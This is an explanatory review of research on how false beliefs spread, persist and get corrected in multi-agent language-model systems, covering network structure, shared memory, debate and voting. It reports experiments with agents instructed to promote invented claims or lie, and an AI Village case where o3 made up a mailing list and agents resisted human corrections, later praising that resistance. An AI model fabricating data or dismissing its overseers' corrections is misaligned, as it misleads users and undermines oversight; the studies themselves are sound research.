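Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, measured the effect of both size and arrangement on factual questions. Agents on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max answered, read their neighbors' answers and revised their own over five rounds, while the experiment introduced false claims. Jamshidi divides the rate of false claims in the last round by the rate in the first, so a value above 1 means that discussion made matters worse:

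| Arrangement of six agents | False claims | Last round relative to first | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 9.1% | 1.18 | 84.2% |
| All-to-all | 12.6% | 1.37 | 80.8% |
| Scale-free (a few agents have most of the links) | 13.9% | 1.45 | 79.5% |

The rate of false claims rose from 9.4% with three agents to 15.7% with twelve, and from 8.2% after one round to 16.1% after ten.

Jamshidi also estimates a reproduction number, which is the sum of the probabilities that an agent adopts a claim from each agent it reads, averaged over all agents. It was 0.86 in the ring and 1.13 in the all-to-all group. Each agent reads one or two others in a ring and five in the all-to-all group, so the probability per link must have been much lower there. This matches the pattern in Xie and colleagues' values of *β*.

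Without the introduced claims, the last round had slightly fewer false claims than the first (a ratio of 0.94). Groups of six with no special protection also made fewer false claims than a single agent (11.8% compared with 13.1%). The results therefore do not mean that discussion generally spreads error. Some of the paper's figures conflict. It gives the rate of false claims without interference as 1.8% in one place and 0.6% in another, and it does not always list the same models. The ranking of the arrangements is plausible, but the exact numbers deserve little weight.

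Kim, Gu and colleagues varied group size from one to nine agents with two Gemini models and found that adding agents improved performance at first, but performance later declined. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from a coordinator and more than five agents. Because the total budget was fixed, each agent in a larger group could do less reasoning, which could explain the decline even if no errors spread between agents.

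#### From chance to certainty

Size can also change how predictable a group is. Flint, Aiello and colleagues studied a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026). Agents meet in random pairs, and each picks one of two words. Both gain 100 points if their words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings and never sees the whole group, but groups usually settle on one word.

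To simulate large groups, the researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after each of the 1,365 possible histories, and then drew choices from those probabilities. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", groups that reached agreement settled on "African" at these rates:

| Number of agents | Share of groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
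| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few chance matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group. As the group grows, chance averages out, until a slight bias in how the model responds to its history decides the outcome every time. The group size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

A group's choice was hard to predict from the preferences of single agents. GPT-4o had almost no initial preference between "White" and "African", so the group's preference came from the interaction. Four models had nearly identical leanings between "her" and "his" when tested alone, but groups of agents running two of the models settled on "her", while groups running the other two settled on "his". In one case, groups of six or more Llama agents tended to settle on the word that a single agent was less likely to choose.

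The study does not show that large groups settle on false claims, because neither word in a pair is true or false. But if errors behave the same way, tests on small groups may not predict what large groups do. Ten trials with a small group might show an occasional failure, while a group of 1,000 on the same model fails every time or never. Flint and colleagues used one model per group and let any agent meet any other, so groups that mix models or limit which agents can meet could behave differently.

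### When fewer links preserve a true minority view

Extra links can spread errors, but philosophers who study how scientific communities learn have found that they may also do harm even when everyone reports honestly and reasons well. Zollman (2007) simulated scientists who share experimental results with some or all of their colleagues in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*. In some settings, the community was more reliable when its members knew less about each other's results.

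Suppose doctors know that an old treatment works half the time, but don't know that a new one is slightly better. Each doctor uses the treatment that currently looks best and learns from their own results and those of the doctors they are in contact with. If early trials of the new treatment go badly by chance, and everyone hears about them, all the doctors may return to the old treatment. Nobody then collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If there are fewer links between doctors, some don't hear the bad news and keep testing the new treatment. Their results can eventually persuade the rest.

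In one simulation with ten researchers and a new treatment that worked 50.1% of the time, the community found the better treatment 89% of the time when everyone shared results with everyone, and 97% of the time when each researcher shared only with two neighbors.

Zollman found a robust trade-off between reliability and speed. Sparse networks are more reliable, but good results also take longer to travel through them. An organization that has to restore a checkout within the hour may prefer a faster answer with a greater chance of error.

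#### How general the effect is

*In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) reran such models with other settings and found that the benefit of fewer links often disappeared. The benefit arises mainly when the problem is hard enough that honest evidence is often misleading.

Suppose the old treatment works 50% of the time. If the new one works 50.1% of the time, a trial with 1,000 patients has about a 46% chance of fewer than 500 successes, which would make the new treatment look worse. If it works 55% of the time, that chance is less than one in 1,000. In the second case, there are hardly any misleading results to block, so having fewer links only delays the spread of accurate ones.

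Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that reducing contact is "a robustly poor recommendation" for real communities. Their simulations can't establish this for every case, but not reducing contact is a sensible default when nobody knows how hard the problem is. Angere and Olsson (2016) favor sparse networks more and cite studies from several fields in which dense communication harmed group performance. In a review of the field, Zollman (2025) concludes that there is no simple relationship between network structure and belief, because the best network depends on the learning problem and the community.

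Conformity has a more consistent effect. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) gives the agents in such models a wish to agree with others and finds that this makes communities less accurate in almost all the settings and networks tested. Reducing agents' tendency to conform may therefore be safer than removing links between them.

#### Whether it applies to AI agents

The scientists in these simulations share data and update their beliefs correctly, but AI agents often share only conclusions and may adopt one that conflicts with their own evidence. The case for fewer links could therefore be stronger for AI agents than in Zollman's model, because a link can pass on an error without the evidence that would expose it. None of the studies above tested whether a true minority view lasts longer in sparse groups of AI agents. Jamshidi and Xie et al. both measured the spread of errors, not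 whether agents continued to investigate.

The mechanism fits the outage. Once the deployment agent reads that the failure began at 13:05, it stops examining the payment settings, and no other agent has a reason to start.

A group can change who reads whom as its work proceeds. Agents could investigate separately at first and read each other's findings later, which would limit the loss of speed to the first stage. Lattimer and colleagues organized mathematical agents into phases, and these agents did better than a team without phases. But the phases also added checks on each promising answer, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from keeping the lines of inquiry separate.

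## How false beliefs outlive their source in shared memory

A claim in a shared file or searchable store can outlast the agent that wrote it. Even if the log agent in the outage noticed its mistake, the incident notes would still list the start time as 13:05.

### How one source comes to look like several

When agents find a claim in shared memory and believe it, each may add a note restating it in its own words. Later searches return several notes that agree but all come from a single source.

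*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents running on GPT-5.5 that discussed an invented product, the "Xiaomi Smart Band Rowan". One agent's first search returned two pages about real Xiaomi bands and an article by the agent promoting the claim. The searching agent noticed that only one source mentioned the Rowan and answered that it was uncertain. Its next search returned three articles about the Rowan, one by the promoter and two by agents that had since accepted the claim. A neighbor had also told it that the claim was true. The agent then accepted the claim and published its own article.

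Stored notes often lack the information that would expose such copying. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes agents retrieving entries without their author, original source or time of writing. It also notes that many stores only add entries, so outdated and contradictory claims remain side by side. Summarizing makes this worse. Agents in the AI Village regularly condense their notes, and Kozobarich observes in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that this keeps the conclusions but can lose the doubts and reasoning behind them.

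*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested rules for deciding which claims may enter a shared store. Six agents worked for six rounds, and another agent then answered a question using only the store. If the store held one false claim and no true one, this agent repeated the false claim in 97% to 99% of cases, which is not very surprising, since it had nothing else to go on. When the store also held a true claim, the agent gave only the false answer in 15% of cases and both answers in another 29%. With three or more false entries and one true one, it gave only the false answer in 42% of cases.

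One rule required two independent sources and merged near-identical texts before counting them. It blocked every word-for-word copy of a false claim but admitted 72% of the reworded ones. A version given advance information about which sources were copies blocked both kinds. But it admitted 95% of the false claims that came from two independent sources, so even perfect detection of copies does not establish that a claim is true.

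Copying did not add many new falsehoods in this study. When Li, Wang and colleagues stopped agents running on Claude Opus 5 from reading the store, the agents proposed 2.2 claims per run instead of 8.3, but the number of false claims that entered the store only fell from 28 to 27. The store accepted every claim, so agreement could not help a false one get in. Agreement might matter more in a store that counts each claim's supporters, which the researchers did not test.

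### The Mandela effect in agent networks

The Mandela effect is a false memory that many people share. Yu and colleagues studied a similar effect in groups of six agents, using 540 invented claims (for example, that a pop group had added a member who does not exist). In each group, one agent had instructions to promote one of these claims. The other five were "honest", meaning only that they had no instruction to favor it.

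In each of ten rounds, every agent searched a simulated web, read its neighbors' messages, accepted the claim, rejected it, or reported uncertainty, and then updated its private notes. The promoter and every honest agent that accepted the claim published a supporting article each round. The study had three phases: spread, persistence after the promoter left, and correction.

#### Spread

The table shows how often honest agents accepted the claims, averaged over three communication graphs:

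| Model | Asked alone | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.0% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% |

Some of this acceptance is reasonable, because an article is ordinary evidence that a product exists and no page on the simulated web contradicted the claims at first. But some of the claims were impossible because they violated a mathematical definition, an institutional rule or a law of physics. Agents running on the four Qwen models accepted these 82.4% of the time.

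Agents picked up false claims mainly through search. Agents on Qwen3-8B accepted 85.0% of claims when they could only search, 27.5% when they could only talk to each other, and 6.6% when they had only their private notes. Every agent could search the same pages, which probably explains why the communication graph made little difference to final acceptance for most models.

Acceptance of the false claim was almost as high when honest agents never published anything (83.1%) as when they did (84.4%), so the promoter's own articles were nearly enough by themselves. In a separate test with ten search results, agents accepted the claim 88.1% of the time when one result was fabricated and at least 98% of the time when five or more were. Agents add support to a false claim when they restate and store it, but in this study they rarely needed that extra support to accept the claim.

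The promoter's model also affected how many claims honest agents accepted. Honest agents on Claude Opus 5 accepted 47% of claims when the promoter used the same model, but only 10% of a sample of 100 claims when it used the much weaker Qwen3-8B. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 52% and 31%. Stronger models may write more convincing articles, or agents may find text from their own model easier to believe.

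The false beliefs also affected later work. When the researchers asked agents to recommend three items of the relevant kind, agents running GPT-5.5 included the nonexistent item in 35.5% of their answers, and agents running Claude Opus 5 included it in 15.3%.

#### Persistence

In the second phase, the promoter stopped just before its turn in round 5, but its articles stayed online and the honest agents kept their notes. Between rounds 5 and 10, acceptance changed by no more than 0.8 percentage points at any level of plausibility. When the promoter instead stayed active, acceptance in round 10 was at most 2.6 points higher.

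Yu and colleagues ran this phase only on two small, older models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Nobody published a correction, so the remaining agents had little reason to change their minds. The result shows that such beliefs do not fade by themselves over five rounds, but it does not show how firmly the agents held them.

#### Correction

The third phase used Qwen3-8B and compared two measures applied from the start with two that began after round 5. The promoter left in every case.

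| Measure | Honest agents that accepted the claim | Claims that all five accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| From the start: a reminder to judge independently | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| From the start: an "official source" label on the original web pages | 83.4% | 80.0% |
| After round 5: one article refuting the claim | 57.1% | 53.0% |
| After round 5: a notice to every agent that the claim is false | 27.8% | 10.9% |

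The labels probably did little because the official pages never mentioned the invented items. Searches returned three results, so the supporting articles could crowd out the refuting one, while the notice reached every agent directly. The notice also came from the platform, so either its reach or its authority could explain why it worked better.

The notice contained only a statement that a review had found the claim false, with no evidence. Agents that give up a false belief because of such a notice might give up a true one just as easily if the notice were wrong, but the study did not test this.

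### A false witness who leaves

A false claim can also persist without a searchable store, because testimony that agents have read stays in their contexts. *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 stories in which an object moves several times. Each of five agents sees only some of the moves, and together they have to work out where the object ended up. Every agent first submits testimony, and then the group holds three rounds of discussion. The researchers ran each story once with honest agents and once with a liar that had seen the last move and gave a false account.

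A run counted as successful if at least three of the other four agents named the right place. Across GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5, honest groups succeeded in 72.5% of runs, although they never had a correct majority before sharing their evidence. Most groups did much worse in free discussion on HiddenBench. The tasks differ, but requiring every agent to testify probably helped.

Groups with one liar succeeded in only 14.2% of runs, even though a second agent had also seen the last move and always reported it honestly. The three remaining agents endorsed the liar's account in 71% of their statements and the honest witness's in 25%.

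Poor reasoning does not explain all of this. In a third of the stories, which did the most damage, the liar invented a further move after the real last one. The honest witness's account is consistent with this extra move, so an agent with no reason to suspect a lie would be sensible to believe the liar.

In a test that used only GPT-5.5, Yan and colleagues had the key witness leave before the discussion to separate the effect of a liar's testimony from that of its later arguments. When the witness left without testifying, the other agents succeeded in 93 of 120 stories. When it gave false testimony before leaving, they succeeded in 37, about as few as when the liar stayed. In the last round, 273 honest agents across the 120 runs still cited the false testimony, and 197 of them accepted it.

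#### What observers add

The researchers also added three observers that had seen none of the moves. When the observers only read the discussion, most of them named the right place in 32 runs, compared with 31 for the participants. But the observers settled on the liar's place in only 18 runs, while the participants did so in 51.

When the observers joined the discussion, the whole group was 90% less likely to have a majority for the place the liar named, but it was also less likely to have a correct majority. The observers rarely endorsed either account, so they mostly replaced wrong answers with uncertainty.

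That can be worthwhile if acting on a wrong answer does more harm than having no answer. In the outage, such observers might stop someone from needlessly disabling the backup, but they probably wouldn't find the fault in the payment settings.

### The contact list that never existed

One case from outside the laboratory comes from the AI Village. In 2025, four of its agents were organizing a public event in San Francisco when o3, an OpenAI model, referred to a 93-person mailing list that it had made up. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look up the list. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". The group now had a file that seemed to confirm that the list existed.

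All four agents spent four days trying to recover the contacts, although several people told them repeatedly that the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the help desk. The agents eventually gave up and recognized that the list had never existed. AI Digest gives no single reason for the change. Tekofsky estimates in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that each agent spent more than eight hours on the search.

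The agents' notes seem to have kept such beliefs going. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* quotes an organizer's message about a related belief, that the group had lost responses to its sign-up form. The organizer thought one agent had hallucinated the responses and all the agents had then recorded this in memory. Tekofsky adds that o3 often filled gaps with plausible placeholder data and later forgot it was fake.

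Kozobarich describes a similar incident in which agents spent a day searching for a nonexistent document and took the correction from humans as gaslighting. They treated their own logs of searching for and discussing the document as evidence that it existed. An agent later wrote a history of the Village that praised the group for trusting its "collective experience over official pronouncements", so the shared record presented the agents as right to resist the correction.

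These are single cases, and Tekofsky calls the Village's results existence proofs, which show what can happen but not how often. The organizers removed o3 after it kept spreading made-up information for months, and models from late 2025 made up much less.

### Why retracted information still influences people

People also keep using information after someone has corrected it, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In Johnson and Seifert's classic experiment, participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message implied that carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders had played a part. Some participants later read that the warehouse had contained no such materials. Many of them still mentioned the paint or gas when explaining, for example, what had caused the explosions.

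Corrections help, but *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* notes that people who saw false information often still rely on it after a correction more than people who never saw it. Forgetting the correction doesn't fully explain this, because people who remember the correction show the same effect.

*Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* describes two kinds of explanation for why people keep relying on a false claim after it has been corrected. One is that the claim and its correction compete in memory, and sometimes people recall only the claim. The other is that the correction leaves a gap in people's mental model of the event. If a correction rules out the reported cause of a fire without giving another, people still fill the gap with the old cause.

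If the second explanation is right, people should drop the false cause more readily when they are given another one. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, report that giving people another cause usually works well. They repeated the warehouse study with 78 people. One group read that the paint and gas had never been there, and another also read that the cause was arson. Both groups mentioned the paint and gas less than people who saw no correction, but the study was too small to show whether the arson explanation helped further.

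An agent with both the claim and the correction in its context does not have to remember either, so the memory explanation applies mainly when a search returns one without the other. The gap left by a correction could also matter for agents. In the outage, "the start time of 13:05 is wrong" offers no other cause, so the backup remains the only suspected cause in the notes. A better correction would be "the errors began at 14:05, five minutes after the new payment settings went live". Neither Yu and colleagues nor Yan and colleagues tested whether offering an alternative cause helps agents.

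### Withdrawing a claim and everything that rests on it

Correcting the start time is not enough if the notes still contain conclusions based on the wrong one. In 1979, the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that stores each belief together with its reasons. As *PACMI* (2026) summarizes it, when a reason no longer holds, the system finds the beliefs that relied on it and withdraws those that no longer have support. It then checks the beliefs that relied on the withdrawn ones, so it can withdraw a conclusion because of an error several steps back.

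Here is how the incident notes might look in such a system when someone discovers that the log uses UTC:

| Claim | Reasons | After the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The first errors in the log are marked 13:05 | Server log | Stands |
| 2. The log uses local time | Assumption | Withdrawn |
| 3. The outage began at 13:05 local time | 1 and 2 | Unsupported |
| 4. New payment settings went live at 14:00 | Record of software changes | Stands |
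| 5. The payment settings did not cause the outage | 3 and 4 | Unsupported |
| 6. A backup began at 13:00 | Database activity | Stands |
| 7. The backup caused the outage | 3, 5 and 6 | Unsupported |

An "unsupported" claim may still be true, but an agent has to check it again before using it. With the start time corrected to 14:05, the payment settings become the likely cause, and little evidence remains against the backup. If claim 5 had a second reason, such as a test showing that the new settings worked, it would still be supported without claim 3.

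In 1986, Johan de Kleer proposed a variant that labels each belief with the sets of assumptions it rests on. The notes could then hold two timelines, 13:05 if the log uses local time and 14:05 if it uses UTC, until somebody checks which one the log uses.

#### A test on an agent's memory

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a single agent that publishes software and other items. An item fails if anything it depends on fails. For instance, if someone revokes a signing key, every library that relies on it also fails, but the announcement names only the key. The agent's memory still contains a note that one of these libraries passed its checks, which was true when the agent wrote it.

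An agent whose memory stored facts separately published 62% of the items that had failed because of something they depended on. The rate was 55% when the failure was one step away and 71% when it was three or more. The researchers' system, Tether, records what each "passed" verdict depends on and marks the verdict as unsettled if any of it fails. With Tether, the agent published 0.3% of such items and ran 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything.

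These results come mainly from simulated conversations that stated each dependency together with the verdict. The agent published 9.4% of the failed items when a dependency came up in a session before the verdict, and 22.1% when it came up in a session after it. Missing records explain nearly all of these publications. The agent published one of the 370 failed items whose chain of dependencies was complete, and 40 of the 81 whose chain was missing a link.

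#### Why free text hides dependencies

Agents usually write their conclusions in ordinary language. A note such as "payment settings ruled out" does not mention the start time, so someone has to work out that it depends on claim 3. In *PACMI*, people marked the dependencies by hand. *TRACE* (2026) uses a language model to look for them and then check each one, but acknowledges that this method can miss some.

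Software could instead record every note an agent read before it reached a conclusion. But *MemShift* (2026) points out that this record only approximates what the conclusion depends on. If the deployment agent read 40 notes and used two, a change to any of the other 38 would trigger a pointless recheck. Asking the agent for its reasons is not fully reliable either, since its explanation may leave out something that influenced the conclusion, as in the experiment by Hsu and colleagues.

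An agent also cannot record an assumption it does not know it is making. The log agent overlooked the time zone, so it would probably have listed the log as its only reason for 13:05 and left claim 2 out of the notes. The system would still work if someone withdrew claim 3 directly, but the discovery about UTC would not trigger that withdrawal automatically.

*Always-On Agents* (2026) describes an open problem: getting a retraction in shared memory to reach every derived copy held by every agent that read the original. Messages can carry a record of their sources, as in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), but a reworded note without such a record looks like a new claim. Wang and colleagues therefore advise an agent that must not make a single mistake to recheck everything if its records of dependencies may be incomplete.

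## Which methods of correction work

A group of agents must find out that a claim is false before it can withdraw the claim and the conclusions built on it. Designers have tried to help groups detect false claims by having agents answer separately and vote, discuss their answers, criticize each other, or check claims against an outside source. Discussion is probably the best known of these methods, but the evidence for it is among the weakest.

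### Separate answers and a vote

In the simplest method, several agents each answer the same question once, and a program picks the most common answer. The agents don't see each other's work, so an error can't spread from one to another.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested groups of five agents on seven benchmarks, which covered arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense, among other subjects. The table shows average accuracy with two small open-weight models:

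| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of discussion | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of discussion | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting was better on average, but not on every benchmark. For Qwen, the advantage came entirely from the two mathematical benchmarks. On plain arithmetic, the vote was right 99% of the time, compared with 76% after two rounds of discussion. On the other five benchmarks, two rounds of discussion did as well as the vote or slightly better. For Llama, the vote did better on five of the seven benchmarks.

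A vote fails when most agents make the same mistake, as copies of one model often do. It also requires answers that a program can compare, and it can't combine facts that different agents hold.

Recording each agent's answer before a discussion preserves information that the discussion may erase. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested models on questions such as what the capital is of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. To answer, a model has to work out an intermediate fact (Spain) that nobody mentions. Ni and Zou looked for this fact in the model's internal activity as it answered. In all four models, some agents that had switched to the majority's answer still represented the intermediate fact behind their original answer.

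The result means that agreement at the end of a discussion can overstate how far the agents have changed their minds. It doesn't show that these agents privately disagreed, because they also represented the fact behind the majority's answer.

### Debate

In 2023, Du and colleagues proposed that agents answer a question separately and then revise their answers in open discussion, in the hope that they would find flaws in each other's reasoning. In early tests, answers to factual and mathematical questions improved. But a group may beat a single agent because it has several answers to choose from rather than because its members discussed them.

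#### Why discussion may add nothing on average

Choi and colleagues argue mathematically that discussion alone does not make agents more likely to be right. They model an agent's belief as a tally. Suppose an agent starts with a tally of 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60% of the time. It then reads five answers from agents like itself and adds them to the tally. On average, three of the five are right, so the tally becomes 9 to 6, which is still 60%. If all five are right, its belief in the right answer rises to 11/15 (73%). If only one is right, it falls to 7/15 (47%). Over many discussions, the gains and losses cancel out, a property that makes the process what mathematicians call a martingale.

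The group's decision can get worse even if this average stays the same, because discussion makes the votes less independent. If five agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time if they judge independently, but 60% of the time if discussion has led them all to the same answer. This may partly explain why longer discussions had worse results in the table.

The argument assumes that agents count answers without judging the reasons for them. If agents did judge the reasons, and right answers came with more convincing ones, belief in the right answers would tend to grow. In the experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly flat from round to round, so the assumption seems reasonable for these models.

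Choi and colleagues also tested how much a reliable signal of the truth could help. Whenever an agent gave the right answer, they locked it in so that later messages could not change it. With Qwen, average accuracy after five rounds rose from about 71% to 83%, well above that of a vote without discussion. This is an upper limit, since the method requires knowing the answer in advance. It also rewards lucky guesses, because an agent gets several attempts and keeps its first right answer. A more practical version, in which agents kept any answer that matched the majority's, reached 75% to 76%, which beat ordinary debate but not the vote without discussion.

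#### Debate compared with working alone

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared debate among ten copies of a model with a setup in which each copy reviewed only its own answer. Both methods ran for three rounds and ended in a vote. The experiments used three open-weight models and two difficult benchmarks, one in mathematics and one with multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and accounting.

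Debate was less accurate than agents working alone in all six combinations of model and benchmark, although some of the differences were small enough to be chance. It also used at least twice and up to 3.4 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes). Ministral-3-8B did worst on mathematics, scoring 20.7% with debate and 48.3% when agents worked alone. Ministral agents that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the other agents' answers.

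In a third version, agents read reasoning about unrelated problems. With Qwen on mathematics, this worked better than reading reasoning about the same problem (63.2% compared with 58.8%). Much of the improvement that people credit to debate may therefore come from trying the question again.

#### When debate helps

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) tested debate in groups of three agents, where one, two or all three had read a passage supporting a wrong answer. A group with only one misinformed agent can look resistant to misinformation just because the other two outvote it. The study therefore compared each debate with a vote among three answers given separately, with the same number from misinformed agents as in the debate.

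With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points worse for all three models tested. With two or three misinformed agents, debate was up to 24 points better, though Llama-3.3 benefited only on some tasks. Even after debating, groups in which all three agents had read the false passage scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had not read it.

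Adoption of the misinformed agent's answer also depended on speaking order, ranging from 24% to 62% when that agent spoke last and from 0% to 17% when it spoke first. Debates used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, compared with 900 to 4,800 for votes.

Debate can also help when agents know different things and share them, as the structured exchange on HiddenBench requires them to do. It can also help a judge who can't see the evidence. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, cites work by Kenton and colleagues in which a judge model answered questions about an article better after hearing a debate between models that could read it.

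Most of these experiments used small or older models and short-answer questions. Current models may gain more from working together. The mathematics teams studied by Lattimer and colleagues did, but the best of those teams did more than discuss.

### Critics and real disagreement

A group can also assign a devil's advocate to argue against its favored answer. Much of the research on devil's advocates in human groups compares them with people who really disagree.

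#### Evidence from human groups

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that compared sincere dissent with a devil's advocate. Each participant considered a case about compensation, favored a low amount, and learned that two others did too. A fourth person either agreed or argued for a high amount. Some participants believed this person was sincere and others believed the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, but the arguments were the same in both cases.

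*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports an experiment in which people came up with more and better solutions when they faced a sincere minority than when they faced a devil's advocate. This held whether they knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, knew that the advocate disagreed with it, or did not know. In the researchers' earlier work, a devil's advocate had mainly led people to think of more support for their original view. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending, and that even a mistaken dissenter makes it easier for others to disagree with a majority.

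*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) tested whether disagreement improves a group's decisions. 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates in a hidden profile, a task where members have to combine their information to see which option is best. Groups whose members all started out favoring the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that disagreed at the start succeeded significantly more often, even when every member favored a wrong candidate, and more often still when one member already favored the best one. The main reason was that they discussed the candidates more intensively. Having one dissenter helped as much as having all three members favor different candidates.

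Stasser and Titus had found no such benefit in 1985. In their experiment, 12% of groups with conflicting preferences chose the best candidate, compared with 24% of groups without them. However, they tried to create disagreement only by varying the facts each person received, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note that this did not work very well.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews in which devil's advocates improved group decisions, although the benefit may come from following an orderly procedure. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro) compared the method with dialectical inquiry, another formal way of introducing dissent, in 25 groups. The groups with a devil's advocate based their plans on better assumptions but took longer to produce them.

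For agents, the most useful difference between critics may be whether they have evidence of their own. The support agent in the outage could object to the 13:05 start because it received its first complaint at 14:07. An agent that was told to object but couldn't see the complaints would have to make up a reason. None of the studies described here gave agents the same objection while varying only whether it was sincere.

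#### Tests of critical agents

Agents can easily be made to sound more critical, but critical language is poor evidence that they have reconsidered anything. Qian had groups of two or three agents discuss political and social questions, with an instruction at each turn to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies and 10% to 19% of hostile ones. Yet in more than 90% of cases, an agent ended the debate with the option it had started with. The questions were matters of opinion, so keeping an answer was not a mistake. Each debate could also mix tones, so the result does not isolate the effect of hostility.

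Adding a reviewer at the end did not work well either. Becker and colleagues added an agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote. It changed 2% to 25% of the final answers but never improved accuracy, and for two models it lowered accuracy on moral questions by 7 and 8 points. The researchers note that the list came after the other agents had stated their solutions.

*Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) studied teammates that monitor each other in Overcooked, a game in which players cook soup together against the clock. Each team had four agents running on GPT-5.4 mini. In most games, one agent had hidden instructions to cause trouble by breaking promises, taking over other players' jobs, or putting ingredients in inconvenient places.

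Teammates eventually named the disruptive player in at least 88% of games for each kind of disruption, but teams recovered much less reliably. Recovery was more common when a single message both named the player and explained what was wrong. Such messages appeared in 61% of games with a promise-breaker, where teams recovered most clearly, but in only 31% of games with misplaced ingredients, where teams recovered little. The messages may not have caused the difference in recovery, because misplaced ingredients are also harder to diagnose and work around.

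The researchers then told agents to identify who was causing a problem and confront them directly. Teams with misplaced ingredients improved from 2.7 to 4.8 soups per game, but teams with no disruptive member fell from 8.0 to 5.0. Agents blamed teammates for ordinary delays, and each accusation interrupted both the accuser and the accused. The exact size of these effects is uncertain because the paper's averages across all three kitchen layouts without the stronger instruction are 4.7 and 7.4 soups, not 2.7 and 8.0. The experiment involved disruptive actions rather than false claims, so it is only indirect evidence about correcting beliefs.

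### Speaking up and reading back in aviation

Airlines have faced a similar problem, in which one crew member notices a danger but does not get the others to act. In 1978, a United Airlines plane ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while the captain was dealing with a landing gear problem. Other crew members knew that fuel was running low but did not warn him firmly enough. After this and other accidents, airlines developed crew resource management training. Junior crew members practice stating a concern clearly and repeating it if nobody responds, and captains practice inviting and answering concerns.

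In 2001, Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 reports on this training. Crews generally liked it, learned from it and changed their behavior, but the reviewers could not establish whether it made flying safer. Accidents are rare, and aircraft and warning systems improved over the same decades, so the effect of training is hard to isolate. Aviation therefore provides good evidence that people can learn to speak up, but weaker evidence about how many accidents this prevents.

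Pilots also repeat important instructions back to air traffic controllers, who can then correct a wrong altitude or runway. This catches errors in hearing, but not instructions that were wrong from the start. If the coordinator in the outage had read back "13:05 local time", for example, the log agent would have confirmed it.

Agents rarely receive text incorrectly, so repeating a message word for word would help them little. The receiver might instead state what it plans to conclude from the message. If the deployment agent replied, "I will rule out the payment settings because the outage began at 13:05", the log agent would know how much depended on its reading of the log. This suggestion is based on an analogy with aviation, and the studies described here did not test it on agents.

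### Checks against something outside the group

Votes, debates and most critics use information the group already has. An outside check adds evidence that the group's beliefs cannot change, such as a test result, a calculation or an original document. The checker works out what they should observe if the claim is true, then compares that with what they actually observe. For example, if an outage began at 13:05 local time, sales should have stopped at about that time, and the payment records can confirm whether they did.

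Several results described earlier support such checks. In Singh and Pawar's experiment with financial reports, far fewer errors survived when programs compared the figures with reference values. The agents that reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also had a program to check every line, so an invalid step could not pass even if they all agreed on it. The locked-in answers in the experiment by Choi and colleagues show how much a reliable check of this kind could improve discussion.

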